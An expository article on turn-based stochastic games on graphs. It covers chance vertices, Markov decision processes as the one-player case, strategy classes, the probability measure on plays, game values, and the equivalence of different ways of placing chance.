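# Chance vertices in stochastic games, and the Markov decision process as the one-player case

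## What is a chance vertex, and how does it enter a game on a graph?

A stochastic game is one whose course depends on both the players' choices and chance. In the form that computer scientists study, the players move a token around a graph, which is a set of points (vertices) connected by arrows (edges). At some vertices, a player chooses which edge the token takes. At a chance vertex, a random draw selects the edge, with probabilities that the rules of the game fix in advance. Backgammon is similar in that the dice determine which moves are available and the players choose among them.

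*A Survey of Stochastic ω-Regular Games*, by Chatterjee and Henzinger, describes an important use of games on graphs, which is designing and checking reactive systems. These are programs and devices that keep responding to their surroundings. One player represents the decisions under the system's control, and the other represents the rest. Chance vertices represent events that are uncertain but not hostile, such as a message that sometimes gets lost. When only one player has decisions to make, the stochastic game is a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of planning under uncertainty.

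### Games without chance

*Games on Graphs* (Bertrand, Bouyer-Decitre and colleagues, 2023) starts with the simpler case without chance. The arena is a finite directed graph in which each vertex belongs to one of two players, Max and Min. A token starts on some vertex. At each step, the owner of the token's current vertex picks an outgoing edge, and the token moves along it to the next vertex. Every vertex has at least one outgoing edge, so the token never stops. Its infinite path is called a play, and any finite initial part of a play is called a history.

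The player who owns the current vertex chooses the next move, so Max and Min need not alternate. If an edge leads from one of Max's vertices to another, Max can move twice in a row. Both players see the whole arena and every move, and whatever Max gains, Min loses.

The arena says nothing yet about who wins. For that the game needs either an objective, which is a set of plays that Max wants to occur, or a payoff, which assigns a number to each play. Six of these come up again and again:

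- Reachability: Max wins if the play visits a target vertex at least once.
- Safety: Max wins if the play never visits a forbidden vertex.
- Büchi: Max wins if the play visits a chosen set of vertices infinitely often.
- Parity: each vertex carries a whole number, its priority, and Max wins if the largest priority that occurs infinitely often is even.
- Discounted sum: each edge carries a number, its weight, and Max receives w₀ + λw₁ + λ²w₂ + …, where w₀, w₁, w₂ and so on are the weights along the play and the discount factor λ lies strictly between 0 and 1.
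- Mean payoff: Max receives the long-run average of the weights, that is, the limit of (w₀ + w₁ + … + wₖ₋₁)/k as k grows.

The averages in a mean payoff may not converge, because a play can alternate between ever longer stretches of high and low weights. In that case, Bertrand and colleagues usually take the lower limit of the averages. The discounted sum converges because the factor λ shrinks the later weights fast enough.

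The first four items are among the ω-regular objectives in Chatterjee and Henzinger's title, and they overlap considerably. Safety is the opposing player's objective in a reachability game. If Max wants the play to reach a vertex, Min wants it to avoid that vertex forever. A Büchi objective is a parity objective with two priorities, 2 on the chosen set and 1 everywhere else.

The convention for parity also varies between papers. Bertrand and colleagues use the largest priority that recurs, while Chatterjee and Henzinger use the smallest. If a play settles into the priorities 3, 6, 3, 6 and so on, Max wins under the first convention and loses under the second. The difference is only notational, because subtracting every priority from a large enough even number translates one convention into the other. With 8, for instance, 3 and 6 become 5 and 2, so the smallest recurring priority is now even.

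### Adding chance vertices

A stochastic game needs one more kind of vertex and one more piece of data. Its arena consists of:

- a finite directed graph with vertex set V and edge set E, in which at least one edge leaves each vertex;
- a division of V into three sets that do not overlap, V(Max), V(Min) and V(chance);
- for each chance vertex v, a probability distribution over the next vertex, which means a number p(w | v) ≥ 0 for every vertex w, with all these numbers adding up to 1.

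When the token is on a chance vertex v, it moves to w with probability p(w | v). The other rules are unchanged, and objectives are still sets of plays. The players' decisions now determine a probability distribution over plays rather than a single play.

Chance vertices go by several names. Bertrand and colleagues call them random vertices, and Chatterjee and Henzinger call them probabilistic states. Zielonka (2018), in *Simple Stochastic Games*, describes them as states that "nature" controls. The moves from a random vertex need not be equally likely, so it may send the token one way 99 times in 100.

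A small example is an arena with six vertices. Max owns a, Min owns b, and c and d are chance vertices. The vertex t is Max's target, and s is a losing sink, a vertex that the token can enter but never leave.

| Vertex | Who moves | Edges |
|---|---|---|
| a | Max | to b or to c |
| b | Min | to a or to d |
| c | chance | to t with probability 1/2, to a with 1/4, to s with 1/4 |
| d | chance | to t with probability 3/5, to s with 2/5 |
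| t | nobody has a choice | to t |
| s | nobody has a choice | to s |

Max wants the token to reach t, and Min wants to prevent it. The loops at t and s are there only so that every play is infinite. Once the token reaches either vertex, the outcome is decided, and it does not matter who owns them.

From a, Max can move the token to the chance vertex c or to Min's vertex b. From b, Min can move it to the chance vertex d or back to a. Max wins the play a, b, d, t, t, t, …. Min wins the play a, c, a, c, s, s, s, …, in which the first draw at c returns the token to a and the second sends it to s. Min also wins the play a, b, a, b, …, which visits no chance vertex, because the reachability objective requires the token to reach t.

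In this table, an edge leaves a chance vertex exactly when its probability is positive. Most authors include this convention in the definition. Zielonka defines the successors of a nature state as the states with positive probability, and Chatterjee and Henzinger require the same. *Alternating Tree Automata with Qualitative Semantics* (2020) requires an edge to every outcome with positive probability, but also allows edges with probability 0.

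Suppose we add an edge from d to a with probability 0. The odds at d stay the same, but the graph now contains the path a, b, d, a, which looks like a legitimate history although its probability is 0. Someone who looked only at the arrows would wrongly conclude that the token might get back from d to a. The usual convention rules out such edges, so whether the token has any chance of getting from one vertex to another depends only on the graph, not on the exact probabilities. Bertrand and colleagues do not include the convention in their definition, so they have to check separately that an edge's probability is above 0 when they compute the vertices from which Max has a positive chance of reaching the target.

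### Why nature is not a player

Chance is often called a third player, which is convenient, although it has almost none of the features that make Max and Min players. In *Stochastic Games*, Gimbert lists the three players as "Maximizer, Minimizer and Nature", and the tree-automata paper has a player named Random.

Nature has no objective, and the definition of the game gives it no payoff. The probability p(w | v) depends only on v and w, so the probabilities at c are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 on every visit, however well Max has played so far and whatever Min plans to do next. A player's strategy, by contrast, may depend on the whole history.

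Both players also know the probabilities before the game begins, since these are part of the arena. They don't know how a particular draw will turn out, but they see the result as soon as the token moves. When the token is on b, Max has to consider every choice Min might make, including one Min makes because it hurts Max. At d, Max only has to consider the probabilities 3/5 and 2/5, which neither player can change. A strategy profile therefore lists one strategy for Max and one for Min, but none for nature.

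*The Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Stochastic Multiplayer Games* (2011) defines a game with any number of players. Each player controls some vertices, and a vertex that no player controls is stochastic.

Berthon, Katoen and Zhou (2025), in *A Direct Reduction from Stochastic Parity Games to Simple Stochastic Games*, illustrate the roles of players and chance with two firms competing for market share. The firms are adversaries, and each makes its own business decisions. Policy changes and market fluctuations are random. They can ruin a firm just as its competitor can, but they do not adapt to its plans.

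A chance vertex is assumed to have fixed, known odds. If a machine fails more often as it ages, a single chance vertex for "the machine runs" can't model this, because its odds would have to depend on the past. The usual remedy is to include the relevant part of the past in the vertex, with one copy for a new machine and another for a worn one, each with its own odds. This makes the arena bigger but doesn't change the definition of a chance vertex. If the odds are unknown, the players have to learn them as well as play the game. Berthon and colleagues mention work by Hahn and others that applies reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, to stochastic games with unknown probabilities.

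### Two and a half players

Researchers count chance as half a player because it moves the token but has no objective. A game with Max, Min and chance vertices is called a "2½-player game", and removing one or more of these three kinds of vertex gives the familiar special cases.

| Who has vertices | Name | Number of players |
|---|---|---|
| Max, Min and chance | turn-based stochastic game | 2½ |
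| Max and Min | deterministic two-player game | 2 |
| one player and chance | Markov decision process | 1½ |
| one player | transition system | 1 |
| chance | Markov chain | ½ |

In a transition system, a single player chooses a path through a graph, with no opponent and no randomness. A Markov chain has no players, and a token moves through the graph at random according to given probabilities.

These classes are nested. Berthon and colleagues define an MDP as an arena in which Max's set or Min's set is empty, and a Markov chain as one in which both are. By that definition, every Markov chain is also an MDP, just as every deterministic game is a stochastic game with no chance vertices. A result about all stochastic games therefore holds for every class in the table, while a result about MDPs may not hold for games with two players.

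In the six-vertex arena, giving b to Max turns the game into an MDP, because Max then decides at both a and b, and only the draws at c and d remain outside Max's control. A game can also be an MDP in effect while the other player still owns vertices, provided each of those vertices has only one exit, since that player then has no choices to make.

### Where chance moves come from

Chance moves are older than games on graphs. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) distinguished the moves that a player chooses from those that a random device makes, such as the deal in a card game. Harold Kuhn's *Extensive Games and the Problem of Information* (1953) represented a game as a tree in which some branching points belong to the players and others to chance, and each branch at a chance point has a probability.

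A path in a tree never returns to a point it has left, so each point records the entire history that led to it. A graph can have cycles, which make it far more compact. The six-vertex arena would be infinite if drawn as a tree, because the token can go from a to b and back any number of times.

Lloyd Shapley's *Stochastic Games*, also from 1953, allowed play to return to the same position. Both players choose simultaneously, and their choices together determine the probability of each possible next position. Turn-based games are the special case in which, at each position, at most one player has more than one option. In 1957 Dean Gillette introduced stochastic games scored by mean payoff, including games with perfect information, which are closely related to the turn-based games here.

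Anne Condon then simplified the model in *The complexity of stochastic games* (1992). Her arena has max, min and "average" vertices, a start vertex and two sinks, the 0-sink and the 1-sink. Max wants the token to reach the 1-sink. According to Srivathsan's restatement of the definition in *Simple Stochastic Games*, exactly two edges leave every vertex except the sinks, and the token leaves an average vertex along each edge with probability 1/2. Condon asked how hard it is to determine which player has the better chance of winning.

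Shapley introduced the general model of stochastic games, and Condon introduced the simplified version that computer scientists took up. Berthon and colleagues credit Shapley with introducing stochastic games, while Bertrand and colleagues credit Condon. The dates leave little doubt that Shapley came first, and Bertrand and colleagues themselves cite a theorem he proved in 1953.

The name "simple stochastic game" has since been used more broadly. Berthon and colleagues apply it to any turn-based stochastic game with a reachability objective, regardless of the number of edges or the odds, so it covers the six-vertex example. That example does not meet Condon's stricter definition, because c has three edges and d has uneven odds, but both can be simulated with fair coin flips. For c, one flip sends the token either to t or to a second flip, which sends it to a or to s. For d, three flips have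 eight equally likely results, of which three lead to t, two lead to s, and three lead back to d. The odds of t against s are then 3 to 2, as in the original game. Bertrand and colleagues give a general construction of this kind. It turns a game with n vertices, whose probabilities take k bits to write down, into a game with on the order of n(log n + k) vertices, and each player's prospects from the original vertices stay the same.

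## How do strategies and chance together give probabilities to sets of plays?

In the six-vertex arena, the probability that the token gets from a to t depends on the players' strategies as well as the odds at c and d. If Max always moves from a to c, the probability is 2/3, as calculated below. If Max always moves from a to b, it is 3/5 when Min always moves from b to d, and 0 when Min always moves back to a, because the token then never leaves a and b.

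So the set of all plays that reach t has a probability only once we fix a start vertex and a strategy for each player, because otherwise some moves have no definite probability.

### Kinds of strategy

A strategy for Max is a function σ that assigns probabilities to the possible next moves after every history h ending at one of Max's vertices. We write σ(w | h) for the probability of moving to w after h. A strategy τ for Min does the same at Min's vertices. A strategy must specify these probabilities even after histories that it rules out. For example, if Max always moves from a to c, the strategy still includes a choice after the history a, b, a.

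A pure strategy puts probability 1 on a single next vertex after every history, while a randomised strategy may spread the probability over several. A memoryless strategy depends only on the current vertex. A positional strategy is both pure and memoryless, although Chatterjee and Henzinger, among others, also call randomised memoryless strategies positional.

Between no memory and complete memory lie the finite-memory strategies. Such a strategy has a finite set of memory states. After each move, an update rule selects the next memory state, and at the player's own vertices a second rule reads the vertex and the memory state and gives the odds for the next move. Here are examples of what Max could do at a:

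| The choice depends on | Pure | Randomised |
|---|---|---|
| the current vertex | always move to c | toss a fair coin on every visit |
| the current vertex and a finite memory | move to b on odd-numbered visits, to c on even-numbered ones | move to b on the first visit, toss a coin on every later one |
| the whole history | move to b on visits 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, to c on all others | move to b with probability 1/(n + 1) on the nth visit |

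Antonín Kučera's chapter in Apt and Grädel's *Lectures in Game Theory for Computer Scientists* (2011) uses the same six classes. Each class contains the ones above it in the table, and each randomised class contains the pure class beside it.

Max has two positional strategies in this arena, one for each edge out of a. Max has uncountably many pure strategies, because infinitely many histories end at a and a pure strategy can choose separately after each one.

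### The probability of a history

Now fix a start vertex v₀, a strategy σ for Max and a strategy τ for Min. After any history h, let q(w | h) be the probability that the token moves to w next. If u is the last vertex of h, then

- q(w | h) = σ(w | h) when u belongs to Max;
- q(w | h) = τ(w | h) when u belongs to Min;
- q(w | h) = p(w | u) when u is a chance vertex.

In all three cases the numbers q(w | h) add up to 1. Zielonka considers only pure strategies, so at the players' vertices q is always 0 or 1. The definition also works for randomised strategies.

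The cylinder of a history h, written Cyl(h), is the set of all plays that begin with h. Its probability is the product of the move probabilities along h:

P(Cyl(v₀v₁…vₙ)) = q(v₁ | v₀) · q(v₂ | v₀v₁) · … · q(vₙ | v₀…vₙ₋₁).

A cylinder whose history starts anywhere other than v₀ has probability 0.

Suppose the token starts at a and Max always moves to c. The history a, c, a, c, t then has probability 1 · 1/4 · 1 · 1/2 = 1/8. The two factors of 1 come from Max's strategy, and the other two come from the draws at c. If Max tosses a fair coin on each visit to a, the same history has probability 1/2 · 1/4 · 1/2 · 1/2 = 1/32.

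These numbers have to fit together. A play that begins with h must continue in exactly one way, so Cyl(h) splits into the cylinders of the one-step extensions hw, and its probability should be the sum of theirs. It is, because

Σ P(Cyl(hw)) = P(Cyl(h)) · Σ q(w | h) = P(Cyl(h)),

where both sums run over the possible next vertices w. In the example, Max moves to c for certain, so the cylinder of a, c has probability 1. It splits into the cylinders of a, c, t with probability 1/2, a, c, a with 1/4, and a, c, s with 1/4. Applying the same step repeatedly shows that the probabilities of all histories of any given length add up to 1.

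### From histories to sets of infinite plays

Cylinders describe events that are settled after a fixed number of moves, such as "the token is on t after four moves". For most objectives, no fixed number of moves is always enough. For example, if the objective is to reach t, a play that hasn't reached it after a million moves may still reach it later.

To cover such cases, P has to extend from the cylinders to a σ-algebra, a family of sets that contains the set of all plays, the complement of each of its members, and the union of any countable collection of its members. It therefore also contains their countable intersections. We use the smallest σ-algebra that contains every cylinder, and its members are called the Borel sets of plays.

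The extension exists by Carathéodory's theorem, a standard result of measure theory that Main and Randour (2022) use for this purpose in *Different Strokes in Randomised Strategies*. The theorem is applied to the family of finite unions of cylinders. This family contains the complement of each of its members, since the plays outside Cyl(h) make up the cylinders of the other histories of the same length, and a finite arena has only finitely many of those. The probability of a finite union is the sum of the probabilities of non-overlapping cylinders that make it up. The one-step check above guarantees that every way of splitting the union into such cylinders gives the same total.

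Carathéodory's theorem has one more condition, countable additivity. If a set in the family is the union of infinitely many non-overlapping sets in the family, its probability must be the sum of theirs. In a finite arena this holds because a cylinder can never split into infinitely many smaller ones:

1. Suppose that Cyl(h) did split into infinitely many non-overlapping cylinders C₁, C₂, C₃ and so on. No finite number of them would cover it.
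2. Then h would have a one-step extension whose cylinder no finite number of them covers either. If each of the finitely many extensions had a finite cover, those covers together would be a finite cover of Cyl(h).
3. Repeating this step gives longer and longer histories, which together trace out an infinite play in Cyl(h).
4. That play belongs to one of the cylinders, say C₇. Once the histories are long enough, their cylinders lie entirely inside C₇, so C₇ covers them on its own, which contradicts step 2.

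The same argument works for finite unions of cylinders, so adding up finitely many probabilities is enough.

*Optimal deterministic stationary strategies in perfect-information stochastic games with global preferences* (Gimbert and Zielonka, 2016) uses the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem, which constructs the measure directly from the one-step probabilities and does not need a finite set of next positions. *Classification and Basic Tools* (Sorin) uses Kolmogorov's extension theorem, which starts from consistent probabilities for finite stretches of play. On a finite arena, these constructions all give the same measure because it is unique.

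To see why, suppose that two probability measures P and Q agree on every cylinder. If they agree on a set, they agree on its complement, because both give the set of all plays probability 1. If they agree on countably many disjoint sets, they agree on the union. Any two cylinders are either disjoint or nested, so their intersection is empty or a cylinder. By Dynkin's π-λ theorem, P and Q therefore agree on the whole σ-algebra. So to prove that two strategies induce the same probability measure on plays, it is enough to show that they give each history the same probability.

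### Why the usual objectives have a probability

Some sets of plays are not in the σ-algebra, but all the commonly used objectives are. The proofs are short because a finite arena has only countably many histories.

A play reaches t exactly when it begins with a history that ends at t. The objective of reaching t is therefore the countable union of the cylinders of all such histories, so it belongs to the σ-algebra. Safety objectives are complements of reachability objectives, so they belong to it too.

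**Büchi.** A Büchi objective requires the play to visit a given set B of vertices infinitely often. For each n, let Rₙ be the set of plays that visit B at move n or later. Each Rₙ is a countable union of cylinders, by the same reasoning as for reachability. A play visits B infinitely often exactly when it belongs to every Rₙ, so the Büchi objective is the intersection of all the sets Rₙ.

**Parity.** Max wins a play if the largest priority that occurs infinitely often is even. For each even priority k, consider the set of plays that visit vertices of priority k infinitely often and vertices of higher priority only finitely often. This set is the intersection of one Büchi objective with the complement of another. The parity objective is the union of these sets over the finitely many even priorities in the arena.

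### The example from vertex a

Let the token start at a, and let Max always move to c. Min's strategy makes no difference, because the token never visits b. The histories that end with the first arrival at t are

- a, c, t, with probability 1/2;
- a, c, a, c, t, with probability 1/8;
- a, c, a, c, a, c, t, with probability 1/32;

and so on, with each probability a quarter of the one before. Their cylinders do not overlap, since a play arrives at t for the first time only once. The probability of reaching t is therefore

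1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + … = (1/2) / (1 − 1/4) = 2/3.

In the same way, the probability of reaching s is 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3. The only remaining play alternates between a and c forever. For every n, it belongs to the cylinder of the history that ends at its nth return to a, which has probability (1/4)ⁿ. The play's probability can't exceed any of these numbers, so it is 0. The rules still allow this play, and each draw in it has positive probability.

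A set of plays with probability 0 can also be uncountable. Kučera's chapter in Apt and Grädel has an example with a target and two other vertices. The token moves from either of those two to each of the three vertices with probability 1/3. There are 2ⁿ⁻¹ histories that first arrive at the target on move n, each with probability (1/3)ⁿ, and summing over all n gives a probability of 1 that the token reaches the target. The plays that avoid the target forever therefore have total probability 0, although they are uncountable, since every infinite sequence of the other two vertices is one of them.

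When a randomised strategy changes, the probability of reaching a vertex can jump even though the probability of each cylinder changes smoothly. Suppose Min always moves from b back to a, and Max moves from a to c with probability x on each visit and to b otherwise. Let r be the probability of reaching t from a. Then r = x(1/2 + r/4) + (1 − x)r, and for every x above 0 the solution is r = 2/3. With x = 1/1000, the token usually moves between a and b many times, but it almost surely reaches c eventually. At x = 0 it never reaches c, so r = 0.

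### Expected payoff

A payoff f must be measurable for its average to be defined, which means that for every number y the set of plays with f ≤ y belongs to the σ-algebra. Discounted sums and mean payoffs are measurable because they are limits (or lower limits) of quantities that depend only on a finite part of the play.

If f takes countably many values, its expected payoff E(f) is the sum of those values, each multiplied by its probability. For other payoffs it is the Lebesgue integral, which is a limit of such sums. The expectation exists whenever f is bounded, and discounted sums and mean payoffs are bounded on a finite arena.

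For example, the edges from c to t and from d to t could have weight 1 and every other edge weight 0, with discount factor λ. If Max always moves from a to c, the payoff is λ with probability 1/2, λ³ with probability 1/8, λ⁵ with probability 1/32 and so on, or 0 if the token never reaches t. The expected payoff is 2λ/(4 − λ²), which is 4/15 when λ = 1/2. As λ approaches 1, the delay matters less and the expected payoff approaches 2/3, the probability of reaching t.

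Bertrand and colleagues point out that one can give each play a payoff of 1 if it meets the objective and 0 if it doesn't. The expected payoff is then the probability of meeting the objective, so definitions stated for payoffs also cover objectives.

Bertrand and colleagues also distinguish two ways to average a long-run payoff. The first computes the payoff of each whole play and then takes the expectation. The second takes the expected weight at each step and then computes the payoff of that sequence. The results are equal for discounted sums, but can differ for mean payoff if the player uses unlimited memory. Suppose Max can collect 0 or 1 at every step, and plans alternating stretches of 0s and 1s, each far longer than all the earlier ones combined. Max tosses a fair coin at the start and, on tails, swaps all the 0s and 1s. On either plan the running average keeps falling back towards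 0, so its lower limit is 0, and so is the expected payoff over whole plays. But the expected weight at every step is 1/2, so the second method gives 1/2.

The two methods agree when strategies have finite memory. In a finite Markov decision process, they also give the same best achievable value.

### What each player can guarantee

A profile gives a probability of winning, but neither player controls the whole profile. A natural measure of Max's position is what Max can secure against every possible strategy of Min. The lower value of the game at a vertex is

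sup over σ of (inf over τ of P(Max wins)),

where P depends on σ, τ and the start vertex. For a given σ, the infimum is the worst result that Min can inflict, and the supremum is the best of these worst cases over all of Max's strategies. The upper value is the same expression in the opposite order:

inf over τ of (sup over σ of P(Max wins)).

This is the limit to which Min can reduce Max's probability of winning. With a payoff f, E(f) replaces P(Max wins) in both formulas.

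The lower value never exceeds the upper value. For any σ and τ, the worst case for σ is at most the result of playing σ against τ, which is at most the best Max can do against τ. If the two values are equal, their common value is called the value of the game. In turn-based stochastic games, they are equal for every Borel objective.

The lower and upper values of a game can differ. In matching pennies, each player secretly chooses heads or tails, and Max wins if the choices match. With pure strategies only, the lower value is 0 and the upper value is 1, because whoever commits first loses. If the players may randomise, both values are 1/2.

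In the six-vertex example, Max can guarantee 2/3 from a by always moving to c, so the lower value is at least 2/3. Min can hold Max to 2/3 by always moving from b to d. Let u be the supremum of Max's winning probabilities from a against that strategy. If Max first moves to b, Min moves to d and Max wins with probability 3/5. If Max first moves to c, Max wins at once with probability 1/2 and the token returns to a with probability 1/4, so Max wins with probability at most 1/2 + u/4. Hence u is at most the larger of 3/5 and 1/2 + u/4, so u ≤ 2/3. The lower and upper values at a are therefore both 2/3.

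A strategy is optimal if it guarantees the value, and ε-optimal if it guarantees the value to within ε. The definitions use suprema and infima because an optimal strategy need not exist. For example, in one infinite arena, Max can wait for any number of moves and then stop. Stopping after n moves wins with probability 1 − (1/2)ⁿ, and never stopping loses. The value is 1 because Max can get as close to 1 as desired by stopping later, but every strategy wins with probability below 1.

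### Winning surely, almost surely and limit-surely

When the question is whether Max can win outright, chance makes it necessary to distinguish three answers. Chatterjee and Henzinger define them as follows:

- Max wins surely if some strategy σ makes every possible play a winning one, whatever Min does. A play is possible if each of its moves has positive probability.
- Max wins almost surely if some strategy σ wins with probability 1 against every strategy of Min.
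- Max wins limit-surely if, for every ε > 0, some strategy wins with probability at least 1 − ε against every strategy of Min. In other words, the lower value is 1.

Winning surely implies winning almost surely, because the possible plays always have total probability 1. Every other play begins with a history of probability 0, and there are only countably many such histories. Winning almost surely implies winning limit-surely by definition.

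Neither implication works in reverse. Bertrand and colleagues give the example of a vertex u that leads to the target with probability 1/2 and back to u with probability 1/2. The token reaches the target almost surely, because the probability that it is still on u after n draws is (1/2)ⁿ, but not surely, because it could stay on u forever. In the arena where Max keeps waiting, Max wins limit-surely but not almost surely.

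That arena has to be infinite because winning limit-surely and winning almost surely coincide in finite turn-based stochastic games with ω-regular objectives. If such a game has no chance vertices, all three notions coincide. Chatterjee and Henzinger note that the three can differ even on finite arenas when the players choose simultaneously.

Adding chance vertices can also leave both players unable to win surely. Without them, one player can always win surely in a turn-based game whose objective is a Borel set. In the six-vertex example, neither player can win surely from a. If Max moves to c, both t and s are possible, so Max cannot rule out a loss and Min cannot rule out a win for Max. Moving to b doesn't help Max either, because Min can then send the token to d, where s is possible, or back to a.

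### Randomising once or at every move

A player using the strategies defined above, which game theorists call behavioural strategies, randomises afresh at each move. A player using a mixed strategy instead randomises once, drawing a pure strategy before the game begins and following it throughout. In the 1953 paper on game trees, Kuhn also proved that the two methods are equally powerful for a player with perfect recall, meaning one who never forgets earlier observations or choices.

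To make "equally powerful" precise, Main and Randour call two strategies of a player outcome-equivalent if they give the same probability measure on plays from every start vertex and against every strategy of the opponent. By Kuhn's theorem, every mixed strategy has an outcome-equivalent behavioural strategy, and vice versa. Both players in a stochastic game on a graph see every move, so they have perfect recall, and Sorin therefore treats the two kinds of strategy as interchangeable.

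To turn a mixed strategy into a behavioural one, use conditional probability. Say that a pure strategy is consistent with a history h if it makes all of the player's moves in h. Then set

σ(w | h) = (probability of drawing a pure strategy that is consistent with h and moves to w after h) / (probability of drawing a pure strategy that is consistent with h).

When these fractions are multiplied along a history, each denominator cancels the numerator before it, leaving the probability of drawing a pure strategy consistent with the whole history. This is also what the mixed strategy contributes. Min and chance contribute the same factors in both cases, so the two strategies give the same probability to every cylinder and, by uniqueness, to every Borel set.

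Suppose Max tosses a fair coin once and always moves from a to c on heads and to b on tails. Under the equivalent behavioural strategy, Max chooses c or b with probability 1/2 each on the first visit to a, then repeats that choice on every later visit, because only one of the two pure strategies is still consistent with the history. If Min always returns from b to a, Max reaches t with probability 1/2 · 2/3 + 1/2 · 0 = 1/3. If Max instead tosses a new coin on every visit to a, the probability of reaching t against the same Min strategy is 2/3.

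Conversely, suppose the player makes all the random choices in advance, with one independent draw for each history that ends at one of the player's vertices. Together, the draws form a pure strategy, so this procedure is a mixed strategy. No history occurs twice in the same play, so each draw is used at most once, and the product of probabilities along every history is the same as before.

Both directions can fail when a player forgets. Consider a player who chooses left or right twice:

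- A player who can't tell the first turn from the second has only two pure strategies, left both times and right both times. Mixing them never gives left followed by right, but tossing a coin at each turn does so a quarter of the time.
- A player who knows which turn it is but forgets the earlier choice can use one coin toss, before the game, to choose between left twice and right twice. No behavioural strategy has this effect. If left and right are both possible at each turn and the draws are independent, left followed by right is possible too.

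Perfect recall is both necessary and sufficient for behavioural strategies to match mixed ones. *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* (2025) states Kuhn's result as an "if and only if", and *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Product Form* (2021) proves necessity for a wider class of games that includes those with finitely many choices.

The equivalence also depends on unlimited memory, which no real controller has. A player who chooses between two moves by tossing a coin at every step follows a behavioural strategy that needs no memory, yet can produce any infinite sequence of those moves. An equivalent mixed strategy has to draw from infinitely many pure strategies, most of which need infinite memory to reproduce their sequence.

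Main and Randour compared mixed and behavioural strategies when memory is finite. A finite-memory strategy can randomise its initial memory state, its moves or its memory updates. Randomising only the initial state corresponds to a mixed strategy over finitely many pure finite-memory strategies, and randomising only the moves corresponds to a behavioural strategy. Every such mixed strategy has an equivalent finite-memory behavioural strategy, although the conversion can require exponentially more memory states. The converse is false, as the example of the coin-tossing player shows.

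Randomising both the initial state and the moves allows more than randomising the moves alone. The most general class randomises all three components, but it remains just as general if either the initial state or the moves become deterministic, as long as the other two components stay random. Main and Randour show that these differences appear even in games with one player and no chance vertices.

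## Does it matter whether chance is placed on vertices, on actions or in a stopping rule?

In a graph game, the token moves at random from certain vertices, called chance vertices. Shapley's games and the models used in operations research and reinforcement learning attach chance to the players' actions instead. The next state is drawn at random, with probabilities that depend on the current state and those actions. Chance can also enter as a stopping rule, under which the game ends with a fixed probability after each step.

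For turn-based games, the choice is mostly a matter of convenience, because each form translates into the others. The translations change the number of moves, which matters when payoffs are discounted. The translations fail in general when both players choose at the same time.

### Chance on actions

A turn-based game in state-action form consists of:

- a finite set of states, each belonging to Max or Min;
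- for each state u, a finite set of actions, from which the owner of u chooses;
- for each action α at u, a reward r(u, α) and a probability p(v | u, α) of moving to each state v.

The six-vertex example needs only four states in this form, because the draws at c and d become part of the actions.

| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| a (Max) | pass | b |
| a (Max) | gamble | t with probability 1/2, a with 1/4, s with 1/4 |
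| b (Min) | return | a |
| b (Min) | gamble | t with probability 3/5, s with 2/5 |
| t | stay | t |
| s | stay | s |

Adding a chance vertex (u, α) for every state-action pair gives a graph game. The owner of u chooses the edge to (u, α), and from there the token moves to v with probability p(v | u, α). The table has four states and six pairs, so the graph game has ten vertices. Removing the four chance vertices that have only one exit gives back the original arena.

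In the other direction, every vertex becomes a state, and each edge out of a player's vertex becomes a deterministic action. A chance vertex becomes a state with a single action, whose possible results have the same probabilities as the edges out of that vertex. It doesn't matter which player owns this state. Gurvich and Miltersen (2008) use both translations in *On the computational complexity of solving stochastic mean-payoff games* to compare how hard different stochastic games are to solve.

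Placing chance on vertices turns a game with n states and m state-action pairs into a graph with n + m vertices. With 1,000 states and 10 actions at each, the graph has 11,000 vertices, although the number of probability distributions stays the same. The graph can be more compact when several actions have the same distribution. If 50 actions lead to the same lottery over 50 outcomes, they can share one chance vertex with 50 edges in and 50 edges out, while the state-action form lists 2,500 probabilities.

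Adding a chance vertex for each state-action pair puts neither player at a disadvantage. Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2010), in *Randomness for Free*, prove that Max can guarantee a given probability of winning with the added vertices exactly when Max can guarantee it without them, provided the objective ignores those vertices. Their proof also covers games with simultaneous moves, where each combination of a state and two actions gets its own chance vertex.

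*Leveraging the Power of Graph Algorithms* (2022) prefers chance vertices because they allow a uniform treatment of MDPs and games. An ordinary graph is then an MDP without chance vertices, and many graph algorithms carry over.

### One step becomes two

Suppose the payoff of the state-action game is r₀ + βr₁ + β²r₂ + …, where rᵢ is the reward at step i. In the graph, each step takes two moves, one by a player and one by chance, so discounting by β at every move would discount each step twice. The correct factor per move is γ = √β, so that γ² = β. For example, if β = 0.81, then γ = 0.9.

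The rewards may need rescaling too. A reward on the edge that the player chooses keeps its size, because it arrives at move 2i and γ²ⁱ = βⁱ. A reward that depends on the outcome of the draw belongs on the edge leaving the chance vertex, so it arrives one move later and has to be divided by γ.

In the six-vertex example, with weight 1 on the edges from c and d into t and a discount of λ per move, always moving from a to c has payoff 2λ/(4 − λ²). In the state-action form with discount β, the payoff v from always gambling at a satisfies v = 1/2 + βv/4, so v = 2/(4 − β). Setting β = λ² gives 2/(4 − λ²), which is the graph's payoff divided by λ.

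The rewards need different factors under other conventions. In their chapter on MDPs, Bertrand and colleagues multiply the discounted sum by 1 minus the discount factor, so that a constant reward of 1 has value 1. Under that convention, the translated rewards need an extra factor of 1 + γ, because (1 − γ²)/(1 − γ) = 1 + γ. For mean payoff, we double the rewards because only every other move earns a reward.

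The discount factor γ can be irrational when β is rational, as with β = 1/2, which is awkward for exact algorithms. One remedy is to discount by β only on edges that leave chance vertices, but many algorithms assume the same factor everywhere. For example, *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* (Lu, Xiao and Fang, 2026) applies a common discount to every edge, including those that leave chance vertices. We also can no longer remove chance vertices that have only one exit, because some steps would then take one move and others two. Neither problem arises with reachability objectives, which don't depend on how long the token takes.

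### Discounting as a chance of stopping

Now suppose there is no discount, but after each step the game continues with probability β and stops with probability 1 − β. The players collect the reward at step i only if the game has continued through all i draws, which happens with probability βⁱ. For a fixed sequence of rewards, the expected total is therefore r₀ + βr₁ + β²r₂ + …, which is the discounted sum. Shapley's original games had stopping probabilities of this kind, and Gillette's 1957 paper is titled *Stochastic Games with Zero Stop Probabilities*.

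We can move a stopping rule into the chance vertices by adding only one new vertex, where stopped games end. We multiply the probabilities at each chance vertex (u, α) by β and add an edge to the new vertex with probability 1 − β. Gurvich and Miltersen also scale every reward to lie between 0 and 1, and use it as the probability that a game that stops ends at the target rather than at a losing vertex.

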